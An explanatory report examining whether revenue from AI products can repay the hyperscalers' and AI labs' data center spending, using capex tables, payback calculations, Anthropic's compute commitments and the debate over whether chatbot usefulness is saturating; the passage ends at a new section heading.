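# Can new uses of AI pay for the data center buildout, or is its usefulness levelling off?

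## The spending, and what would count as justifying it

The construction of data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models has been speeding up since about 2023. Five American companies, known as hyperscalers because they run computing at the largest scale, pay for most of it: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta (which owns Facebook) and Oracle. In their latest forecasts, they expect to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. Much of the new capacity serves large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI products earn far less than the companies are spending, and economists, investors and engineers disagree about whether paid use can grow enough to close the gap.

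Smaller companies are also building data centers. CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda are neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and Elon Musk's xAI owns its own data centers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capex of these five at about $38 billion in 2025, a tenth of what the hyperscalers spent.

### What the money buys

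The money buys three things: chips and the servers around them, the buildings that house them, and the electricity supply. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis for the bank Goldman Sachs, assumes that one Rubin-generation processor from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, costs about $80,500 with its share of the server and draws 3 kilowatts. Building space for those 3 kilowatts costs $45,000, at $15 million per megawatt, and new power supply costs $7,500, at $2,500 per kilowatt. On these assumptions, roughly 60% of the money goes into chips and servers, which age fastest. Accountants usually spread the cost of AI chips over four to six years, compared with about 20 for a building and 25 or more for a power plant.

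Company reports show a similar pattern. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centers with lives of seven to 40 years. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent an even larger share of its quarterly capex, about three quarters, on short-lived assets, mostly processors and the memory that goes with them. Railways and fiber-optic cables last long enough to be useful even if customers take a decade to arrive, but most of this equipment doesn't.

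### How a dollar travels

Language models read and write in tokens, units of roughly a word fragment, and sellers meter AI use by the token. A model's maker first trains it by adjusting its internal numbers over huge quantities of text until its predictions improve. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Training costs money up front, and customers pay for inference. Lee and Greenbaum argue that the split between training and inference therefore affects when revenue arrives much more than how much the industry has to build.

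The industry's money usually comes from people and companies that use its models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a useful example because it has filed for a stock market listing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.95 billion, most of it from customers who pay by the token and a smaller part from subscriptions. Microsoft combines the two methods, charging a fee per employee for its Copilot assistant and billing for extra use, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

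Anthropic then spends much of that dollar on computing. The company went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. The longer contracts are much larger. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments. The $895.4 billion alone equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, though Anthropic's revenue has been growing very fast.

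The cloud provider passes a share of its revenue on to chip makers. Oracle installed 131,000 AI chips in a single quarter at its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's September earnings call. Nvidia earns a gross margin of roughly 75% on its data center chips, so about $25 of every $100 a buyer pays covers the cost of making them.

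Adding up the revenues of labs, clouds and chip makers counts the same dollar several times. The only new money from use is the payment at the start of the chain, from someone who wanted the work done. Investors' cash also enters along the way when a lab spends more than it earns. The payments arrive at different times, too. Nvidia makes its profit when it sells the chip, while the chip's owner has to earn the price back over years, with whatever protection its customers' commitments provide.

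Some companies play several roles at once. Alphabet designs chips, rents out computing, trains its own Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. Meta sells little AI directly. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that advertising supplied $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in quarterly revenue. So far Meta's AI spending has had to earn a return mostly through advertising, which makes that return unusually hard for outsiders to see.

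### Capex by company and year

Wachter and Wachter, two economists, took the figures below (in billions of dollars) from the companies' filings and forecasts. The last column updates the 2026 figures using what the companies told investors in the autumn.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, earlier forecast | 2026, latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
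| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 810–835 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | about 2.6% |

Spending was flat until 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The earlier forecast for 2026 implied a rise of another 98%. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5% of GDP.

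The totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and all the companies' offices. The flat $150 billion or so of 2022 and 2023 is a fair guide to how much these companies would spend without an AI boom. The totals are also worldwide, but are compared with American GDP. A Financial Times count, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), puts the four largest spenders at $410 billion for 2025, compared with $360 billion in the table, probably mainly because Microsoft's 2025 figure stops in June of that year. For the same reason, the jump in Microsoft's spending from $65 billion to $175 billion overstates one year's growth.

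Fitzgerald, who tracks these budgets each quarter, puts the October guidance of the four largest spenders at a combined $720 billion to $740 billion. They had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) gives Oracle's capex as $90 billion to $95 billion for the financial year that began in June 2026. Adding this brings the total to $810 billion to $835 billion, though the figures cover different periods. Oracle also expects to spend at most $70 billion of its own cash, because some customers prepay. Others bring their own chips, which Oracle's capex doesn't include. Using Oracle's cash figure, the five-company total would be $790 billion to $810 billion.

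Microsoft made the only cut in October, of $5 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, saying that demand still exceeds supply. But some of the growth in spending over the year bought no extra computing. In the spring, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned budget to higher prices for memory and components.

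Lee and Greenbaum estimate $765 billion of AI capex for 2026 from forecasts of Nvidia's chip sales. The match with the hyperscaler total is partly luck, since their figure covers buyers worldwide and leaves out warehouses. Still, the two methods have different gaps and give similar totals, which makes the order of magnitude hard to doubt. No company has given a formal number for 2027, but Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect a clear increase, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for the five companies.

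### What "justified" can mean

People who say the buildout will or won't pay off may be making any of three claims, and the same facts can make one true and another false.

Investors usually consider spending justified if they get their money back with a return. A chip that costs $50,000 and earns money for five years has to bring in about $13,200 a year after running costs to return its price plus an illustrative 10% a year. If newer chips make it uneconomic after three years, it has to bring in about $20,100 a year. In 2026 Brian Nowak of the bank Morgan Stanley asked Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, how the company checked that enough revenue would follow in a reasonable time, given that capital spending was going from about $90 billion to about $180 billion. The answer can differ between layers of the industry. For example, Nvidia's shareholders may do well from chips on which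 a neocloud's lenders lose money.

A second claim is that users and society gain more than the buildout costs. Customers often pay much less than the work is worth to them, and billions of people pay Meta nothing. Suppose a data center costs $100 million to build and run, collects $80 million from customers and does work that those customers value at $150 million. Its owners lose $20 million and its users gain $70 million, so society is $50 million better off, minus the cost of pollution, higher power prices for the neighbors and lost jobs. Those harms are harder to put a dollar figure on than chips are.

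Finally, somebody might mean only that the spending was a reasonable bet given the odds at the time. A company that spends $100 million for a one-in-four chance of $600 million has made a good bet, even though it will lose its money three times out of four. Defenders of the hyperscalers sometimes argue this way, and neither a bad outcome in 2030 nor a good one would settle whether they were right. The odds can't be inferred from the spending either. Wachter and Wachter calculate how large a rise in AI productivity the companies must be expecting, but their calculation assumes that the companies invest sensibly, which is the point in dispute.

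Most of the public argument is about the investors' return. Whether the spending is worthwhile for society needs separate evidence, because one of the main positions is that the buildout will be worthwhile for society but not for investors.

### Saturation

Saturation means that better models, lower prices or more time no longer add much paid use. The claim that AI use is saturating can be about users, tasks or quality, and the evidence for each is different.

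In the simplest version of levelling off, everyone who wants AI already has it, but revenue could still grow. Meta's apps, an older business, had only 3% more daily users in September 2026 than a year earlier, yet the company's revenue rose 26%.

Users may also run out of tasks to give AI. The effect on revenue depends on billing. An extra task adds only cost under a flat subscription, but adds both cost and revenue when customers pay by use. In Microsoft's September quarter, the number of Copilot customers paying by use grew by more than 75%. Pay-by-use activity also more than doubled for the agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. These figures don't suggest saturation in either users or tasks, but growth rates alone are weak evidence of size.

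The third possibility is that a better model adds no value because the current one already does the job. This is more likely when someone asks for a lentil soup recipe than when a company wants to move a million lines of old software into a modern programming language, with everything still working at the end.

Each task has an entry threshold, the model quality below which it isn't worth handing to AI, and a quality ceiling, above which further improvement adds no value. Both are low for the recipe. Chatbots passed the threshold years ago, and once the soup is good and the answer takes a few seconds, a better model can add little. The migration has a much higher threshold and ceiling. Suppose the job takes 500 steps and a single unnoticed mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. At 99.9% it succeeds about 61%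 of the time, and at 99.99% about 95%. Real agents test their work and repair some errors, so their success rates would rise less steeply, but the company would still notice each of these improvements, while the cook would notice none.

A task is worth nothing to an AI seller while model quality *q* is below a threshold *e*. Its value rises as *q* moves from *e* to a ceiling *c*, then stays flat. (Quality is not really a single number.) A better model earns more only from tasks that it newly brings over their thresholds, or from tasks that were already between their threshold and ceiling. Customers whose tasks are past the ceiling have good reason to look for a cheaper model.

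This makes saturation in quality hard to recognize from outside. If the next valuable tasks need much better models than today's, revenue can stall while the models keep improving, and then jump. Until then, the stall looks the same as a permanent limit.

### Three positions

One view is that language models already do most of what most people want from them, and that the remaining tasks are either out of reach or worth little. On this view, paid use will level off well below the level needed to pay for the buildout.

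The opposing view is that each improvement in models makes AI good enough for new kinds of work, as happened with programming. On this view, the markets for that work will be large enough, and will open soon enough, to repay the spending.

Others expect AI to stay useful and spread widely, but think competition, short-lived chips and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will keep the profit from the companies that built it. Users would then benefit, and many investors would not get their money back.

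## How much revenue the buildout needs, and by when

All three positions depend on how much revenue would be enough to pay for the buildout. The best-known estimate comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who has repeated the same short calculation about once a year since 2023.

### Cahn's calculation

*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) estimates that customers would have to pay $1.5 trillion for AI to cover a year of data center spending. Cahn multiplies the data center sales he expects Nvidia to make in the last quarter of the year by four, which gave about $375 billion as of July 2026. He doubles that to $750 billion to cover the rest of the data center, such as buildings and power equipment. He then doubles it again because he assumes that the cloud company and the company selling the AI product together keep half of what customers pay.

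| Date | Revenue Cahn thinks AI needs | Nvidia's yearly pace (a quarter of it) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $210 billion |
| July 2026 | $1,500 billion | $375 billion |

The multipliers didn't change, so the whole rise comes from Nvidia's sales. Every extra $10 billion of quarterly sales adds $160 billion to the revenue needed. Cahn also adds up the four figures and gets roughly $3 trillion for everything built since the launch of ChatGPT. He concedes that actual sales over twelve months would be a better basis than the latest pace, which is higher when sales are growing.

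As a check, Cahn doubles the $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026, and gets $1.5 trillion again. This supports his spending estimate but not his margin assumption, since both calculations assume 50%. Doubling the autumn guidance of $810 billion to $835 billion would give $1.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion, or $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion after first subtracting the roughly $150 billion that these companies would probably spend without an AI boom. Cahn expects the Nvidia-based estimate to become too low, because it misses the chips that Google and others design for themselves and because rising memory prices make everything around the chip more expensive.

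Cahn's $1.5 trillion is what the equipment bought in one year has to bring in over its whole life, rather than each year. But if spending holds steady, the yearly requirement reaches the same amount within a few years. If the equipment lasts five years, it has to bring in $300 billion a year. Spending the same amount again in 2027 adds another $300 billion a year. By the fifth year, five generations of equipment are running at once, and together they have to bring in $1.5 trillion a year. The total then stays there, because a new generation replaces each one that retires. With a three-year life, the total is the same, because three generations run at once and each has to bring in $500 billion a year.

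### Adding a return for investors

Cahn ignores the cost of waiting, for which investors want a return. The standard way to include this is the formula that banks use for mortgage payments:

yearly payment = capex × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that investors want and n is the number of years the equipment earns revenue. At a 10% return, $750 billion of equipment must bring in about $198 billion a year if it earns for five years, or about $302 billion a year if it earns for three. Neither figure includes running costs or anyone's profit beyond the 10%.

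If the companies spend $750 billion every year, the payments level off at about $990 billion a year if equipment lasts five years and $905 billion if it lasts three. The three-year total is lower because investors wait less time for their money. But the companies have much less computing, since only three generations of equipment are running instead of five, and each chip has to earn about 50% more per year. The payments also reach their full level two years sooner.

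Treating all of the capex as five-year equipment overstates the amount needed each year, because about 40% of the money goes into buildings and power supply, by Lee and Greenbaum's figures. Assuming those last 20 years, the 2026 spending needs about $154 billion a year if the chips last five years and $216 billion if they last three.

The table below applies the same method to the actual spending to give a rough timetable. It uses the five hyperscalers' capex, minus $150 billion a year for spending unrelated to AI, and Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. In the table, equipment starts earning the year after purchase. The customer rows apply Cahn's assumption that half of what customers pay reaches the data center.

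| | In 2027, for 2024–2026 purchases | In 2028, with 2027 purchases added |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year chips: payments to data center owners | $201 billion | $394 billion |
| Five-year chips: paid by customers | $402 billion | $788 billion |
| Three-year chips: payments to data center owners | $282 billion | $535 billion |
| Three-year chips: paid by customers | $564 billion | $1,070 billion |

For comparison, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. The 2027 figures are nearly fixed because the companies have already bought most of the equipment behind them. They can still reduce the 2028 figures by buying less next year, so if 2027 is disappointing, they wouldn't necessarily be committed to the full 2028 amounts.

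Cahn's guess that computing takes half of revenue is very close to Anthropic's reported share. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the company's second-quarter computing costs as $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, or 48 cents of each dollar customers pay. But those 48 cents also have to cover the cloud provider's electricity, staff and repairs. Electricity is a small part of this. A 3-kilowatt Rubin processor running all year at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $2,100 of power, while repaying the chip and its share of the building takes about $27,400 a year. Including all the running costs would raise the figures in the customer rows, perhaps by a tenth or a fifth.

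### Other ways to get a figure

The consultancy Bain expected AI to need about 100 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2030, and building the data centers to cost about $500 billion a year. Cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of their revenue, so Bain concluded that they would need $2 trillion in revenue a year. *AI will require $2T in annual revenue*, a 2025 post by Xebec on a semiconductor forum, quotes the central passage of Bain's analysis.

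Bain then looked for customers who could pay that much. It assumed that companies would move all the computing they run on their own premises to the cloud, use AI to save about 20% of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and research, and spend all of those savings on computing. That still left a gap of $800 billion a year. One reader who replied to Xebec objected that companies use AI in order to keep the savings, so even the $1.2 trillion that Bain found looks generous. But Bain counted only existing business budgets, and consumers, advertisers and buyers of products that don't exist yet could add to that total.

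The estimates are easier to compare for the same spending. Suppose that the industry spends $750 billion every year for good, and all the equipment lasts five years:

| Method | Yearly revenue eventually needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Payback formula at 10% | $0.99 trillion | the equipment and a return on it |
| Cahn | $1.5 trillion | the equipment, plus an equal amount for all other costs and profit; no charge for waiting |
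| Bain | $3 trillion | the whole business of a typical cloud company |

Bain's figure is the highest partly because its ratio reflects what a cloud company can spend indefinitely from its own revenue. A company can spend far more than a quarter of its revenue for a few years and still earn a good return if revenue catches up, so Bain's ratio is a better guide to whether the spending can continue than to whether it pays off. Bain's $500 billion is also out of date, since the five hyperscalers will spend far more than that in 2026, although their total is worldwide.

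In 2025, the bond manager PIMCO estimated how many users $200 billion of servers could support. It assumed that each server cost $350,000, produced 2,000 tokens a second and was busy half the time. Together, the servers would produce about 49 trillion tokens a day, enough for 4.9 billion monthly users at about 10,000 tokens each per day. Slightly different assumptions gave anything from 2 billion to 8 billion users. At $20 a month each, 4.9 billion users would pay $1.2 trillion a year. PIMCO noted that if businesses covered that amount purely by cutting labor costs, workers' share of national income would have to fall by four percentage points, nearly as much as it fell between 2000 and 2010, when American manufacturing moved abroad.

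But $1.2 trillion is what the servers could bring in at that price, and repaying them would take much less. At a 10% annual rate over five years, $200 billion of servers would take about $53 billion a year to repay, or 90 cents a month from each of PIMCO's users. Buildings, running costs and margins would multiply that several times, but it would still be well below $20. However, 4.9 billion people would have to pay, and most chatbot users pay nothing. *Economics of the AI Build-Out* (Burch, 2025) cites Anthropic's finding that agents cost 4 to 15 times as much as a chatbot. At 15 times the use, about 330 million users would fill the same servers, and each would have to pay about $13 a month to cover the servers.

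*The cost of compute*, from the consultancy McKinsey, puts AI data center investment through 2030 at $5.2 trillion, with a range from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion depending on demand, but doesn't estimate the revenue needed to pay for it. The central case adds 125 gigawatts, at about $42 billion per gigawatt. Lee and Greenbaum's costs per processor come to about $44 billion per gigawatt, so the two separate estimates roughly agree. Applying Cahn's doubling to McKinsey's range gives a required lifetime revenue of $7.4 trillion to $15.8 trillion. McKinsey assumed the demand to calculate the investment, so its total isn't evidence that the demand will come.

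### How long the chips earn

The accounting lives of four to six years are the companies' own estimates, and much of the argument about the deadline is over whether they are accurate. Burch writes that many AI chips last less than three years, but gives no data. She reasons that AI companies want the newest hardware because it does the same work with much less electricity, and that some models run well only on particular chips.

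This explains why old chips lose value, but their owners won't necessarily switch them off. Once an owner has paid for a chip, it makes sense to run it as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. A processor that uses $2,100 of electricity a year can still earn a little money long after its rent has fallen below what the owner needed to recover its price. This is one reason there can be evidence for both a three-year and a six-year lifespan. The three-year figure may refer to when a chip stops earning well, and the six-year figure to when it stops earning anything.

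Falling rents can reduce returns as much as short-lived equipment can. Suppose the same $750 billion buys equipment that lasts five years but earns 25% less each year. To return 10%, it would have to earn about $308 billion in its first year, slightly more than equipment that earns a steady amount for three years and then stops working. In the fifth year it would earn $97 billion. In that case, an owner who hasn't made a lot of money by the end of the second year probably never will.

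Contracts offer some evidence of what buyers and lenders expect:

- Anthropic is setting up its own dedicated data center capacity, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that it will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest. A company that signs for five years presumably expects the equipment to be useful for most of them.
- Elon Musk's SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity in its Colossus data centers until May 2029, when the oldest chips there will be nearly five years old. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so the end date is a weak promise.
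- Some lenders wanted protection against a fall in the chips' value. A separate company borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Forkast reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guarantees their leftover value on about $30 billion of the debt. If the chips turn out to be worth less than planned, Broadcom pays. Forkast puts debt of this kind at $71 billion, apparently counting a $36 billion deal that was still preliminary.

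Current rents for AI chips are high. Anthropic told investors that the short-term computing behind its third-quarter loss costs much more than what it buys under multi-year contracts. While capacity is this scarce, owners can rent out even old chips. But today's rents don't show what a 2026 chip will earn in 2030, when several times as much capacity may be running.

The accounting dispute is about how many years companies should spread the cost of their chips over when they report profits. Suppose that $450 billion of the 2026 spending goes on chips and servers. Spreading that evenly over six years reduces profits by $75 billion a year, while spreading it over three reduces them by $150 billion a year and by nothing after that. The companies' cash is the same in both cases, because they have already paid. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before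 the 2008 crisis, accused the big technology companies of assuming that their equipment will last too long. He estimated that this would hide about $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028.

The companies disagree about how long their servers will last. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. The same facts about chips can't explain both changes, but the two companies also use chips differently. Meta runs its own services and can move an old chip to an easier job, whereas Amazon has to find someone willing to rent it. Burry's criticism matters most to people who value these companies by their profits. Whether the buildout pays for itself depends on the cash that the chips bring in.

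### Anthropic's promises and its customers' promises

For companies that rent computing, contracts set the deadline for revenue. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because its first prospectus, in October 2026, gave no total and reporters added up different parts of the commitments. Forlini counted $417 billion of capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion that starts between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with leased chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then published a total of $895.4 billion in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*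 (2026).

Anthropic's latest figure for its purchase and lease commitments is $900.9 billion, given in an amendment of November 10 and again in the final prospectus. It covers contracts signed by September 30 or soon after, nearly all of them for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, the payments due by 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Some payments fall due much later partly because buildings last longer than chips. For example, Anthropic has leased a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky for 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

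Some of these commitments are more binding than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays as each provider delivers, so a late data center delays the payments. The SpaceX agreement originally included the 90-day exit, and the two companies have since expanded the agreement to as much as $120.5 billion.

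Anthropic's customers have promised much less, about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June. Herrera and Kahn report that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses paying for what they use, and that many contracts allow customers to cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to increase commitments by offering cheaper tokens to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years.

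The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's current yearly revenue. In the second quarter the company took in about $2.07 for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need about $147 billion of revenue over the same twelve months, a little more than twice the third quarter's pace. That is plausible, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, but growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

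Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Its stock market listing in November then raised about $79 billion for the company before fees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that a group of chip makers and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to invest a further $26 billion on certain conditions. Together these come to about $250 billion, more than half of what Anthropic owes by 2030. So a bad year or two wouldn't ruin it, although much of this money comes from investors who will want a return.

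Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has to order computing capacity years before he knows how much revenue it will bring in. If he orders too little, Anthropic loses customers to competitors, and if he orders too much, it could be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that he plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what he expects. Even if his forecasts are good, there is roughly a one in ten chance that growth will be lower than that.

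### What the labs spend on computing

Only a small part of Anthropic's computing goes into answering paying customers. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Even if all of that was computing, about $6.5 billion, or 73%, went on research and other uses, chiefly developing new models. (Herrera and Kahn give $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That's more than the total, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.)

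This is why people quote such different profit margins for the same company. Subtracting $2.4 billion from revenue of $16.3 billion leaves a margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Subtracting all computing costs leaves 45%. PitchBook (2026), a company that collects data on private investments, had estimated 44% for the second quarter before Anthropic published its accounts. The 85% margin suggests that Anthropic isn't selling tokens at a loss. The 45% margin is more relevant to the buildout, because Anthropic probably couldn't stop training new models and keep its customers while its competitors keep improving theirs.

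Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, Rijo notes, as well as expensive short-term computing. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge, because notes that convert into shares had become more valuable.

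OpenAI's accounts look much weaker, though the available ones are older. Cape Fear Advisors, relying on reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron that the Financial Times checked, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is also an investor. So OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference. It lost $20.92 billion on operations, and $60.4 billion after accounting charges similar to Anthropic's.

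In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, 13 times its revenue in 2025. By February 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI was giving investors a smaller target of about $600 billion through 2030. It isn't clear how much of the original $1.4 trillion OpenAI was contractually required to pay.

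AI companies need more revenue to justify their share prices than to pay their lenders and landlords. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%, to be worth the $965 billion at which investors valued it before the listing. That is about as much as the whole industry needs from customers in 2027 under the five-year assumption. Anthropic's market value was about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19. People who bought shares at that price could therefore lose money even if the data centers pay for themselves.

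### The hyperscalers' cash

If a lab can't pay, the companies that own the data centers take the loss. Whether they can absorb it depends on their free cash flow, which is the cash their business brings in minus their capex. A company with negative free cash flow can't pay for its data centers from its business alone, so it has to borrow, sell shares, use up savings or get its customers to pay in advance.

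The pressure to earn more revenue is rising quickly. The four largest spenders' guidance leaves up to about $225 billion of capital spending for the last three months of 2026, a pace of about $900 billion a year. Meta's third-quarter revenue is about $258 billion annualized, and its planned capital spending for 2026 would take more than half of that before it pays employees. Its operating profit fell by 37% in the quarter, even though sales grew.

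Oracle has less financial flexibility because it needs customers' prepayments to cover $20 billion or more of its capex. If those customers are AI labs spending investors' money, that funding depends on whether the labs can raise more.

Ordinary debt figures also miss much of what the companies owe. EconoTimes reports a European Central Bank estimate that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026. That's about five times the hyperscalers' capex for the year. For example, a company that signs a 15-year lease on a data center still under construction doesn't have to record it as a debt until the lease begins. The central bank warned that such commitments can still act like debt. It drew parallels with the dot-com and subprime bubbles but didn't call AI a bubble.

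These obligations make the spending harder to stop. The 2028 column of the table above assumes that companies can still decide how much to buy in 2027. That is largely true for chips, but companies have much less choice over buildings and power they have already agreed to rent.

### Gains in search and advertising

In both Cahn's and Bain's methods, the revenue has to come from customers who pay for AI or computing. Defenders of the spending object that much of the return will come from products that already make money. If better models help Meta choose which ads to show, for example, the company earns more without selling any AI.

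The objection is right in principle. The relevant gain is the extra profit compared with what the company would have earned without the spending, whatever the product is called. A dollar earned this way also covers more of the cost of chips than a dollar of token sales. When Anthropic sells tokens, the money has to pay for a lab and a cloud provider before any of it repays a chip. Meta owns the chips and sells the advertisements itself, so there is no reason to double its revenue requirement.

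If chips last five years and buildings last 20, Meta needs about $28 billion to $30 billion a year in added revenue to cover its 2026 capex. That is about 11% of its current revenue, every year for as long as the chips last, and another year of similar spending would require about as much again. Meta's quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, or about $53 billion at an annual rate. If AI caused more than half of that growth, it would be bringing in enough to cover the 2026 spending, before running costs.

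Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its revenue growth AI caused. Revenue also grew by 26% in the same quarter of 2025, when capex was about half as large, so there is no sign yet that the extra spending has sped up growth. But growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and AI may have prevented that. The effect is also hard to measure at Google, where part of AI's benefit to search may be keeping users who would otherwise have switched to a chatbot. That would protect revenue but not show up as growth in the accounts.

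Gains of this kind are also smaller for the industry as a whole than for any one company. Business that Meta's better advertisements win from newspapers and television adds to the hyperscalers' combined revenue, but business they win from Google does not, even though both companies have bought chips to compete for the same advertising budgets.

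## The case that usefulness is nearing its limit

Some people doubt that customers will ever pay this much for AI because they think its main uses are already about as good as they will get. They often quote Sam Altman, who told reporters in August 2025 that AI models "have already saturated the chat use case". He added that the models wouldn't get much better and might get worse, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025).

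### What Altman was talking about

Altman was speaking at a dinner for ten reporters in San Francisco, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. The company had withdrawn its older models at the same time, expecting nearly everyone to be happy with the upgrade. Many users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, the model they were used to, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls their reaction the largest backlash in OpenAI's history. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. So Altman had a motive for saying that chatbots had little left to gain, since many of his customers had just asked for the old model.

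Altman didn't think that AI as a whole had reached its limit. He said that the next model, GPT-6, would remember people's preferences and routines and adapt to them. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected ChatGPT's growth to require infrastructure on the scale of the world's largest utilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* suggests that OpenAI was betting on agents for long, complex tasks, which aren't necessarily better at small talk. Some coverage missed the distinction between chat and AI as a whole. For example, a heading in TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* applies "saturated" to the whole AI industry.

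Altman also told the reporters that OpenAI's revenue from its API, the service developers use to build its models into their own software, had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 came out. Some of the increase probably came from people trying out the new model, but developers were spending more in the same week that chatbot users were complaining about it.

### Newport and Marcus

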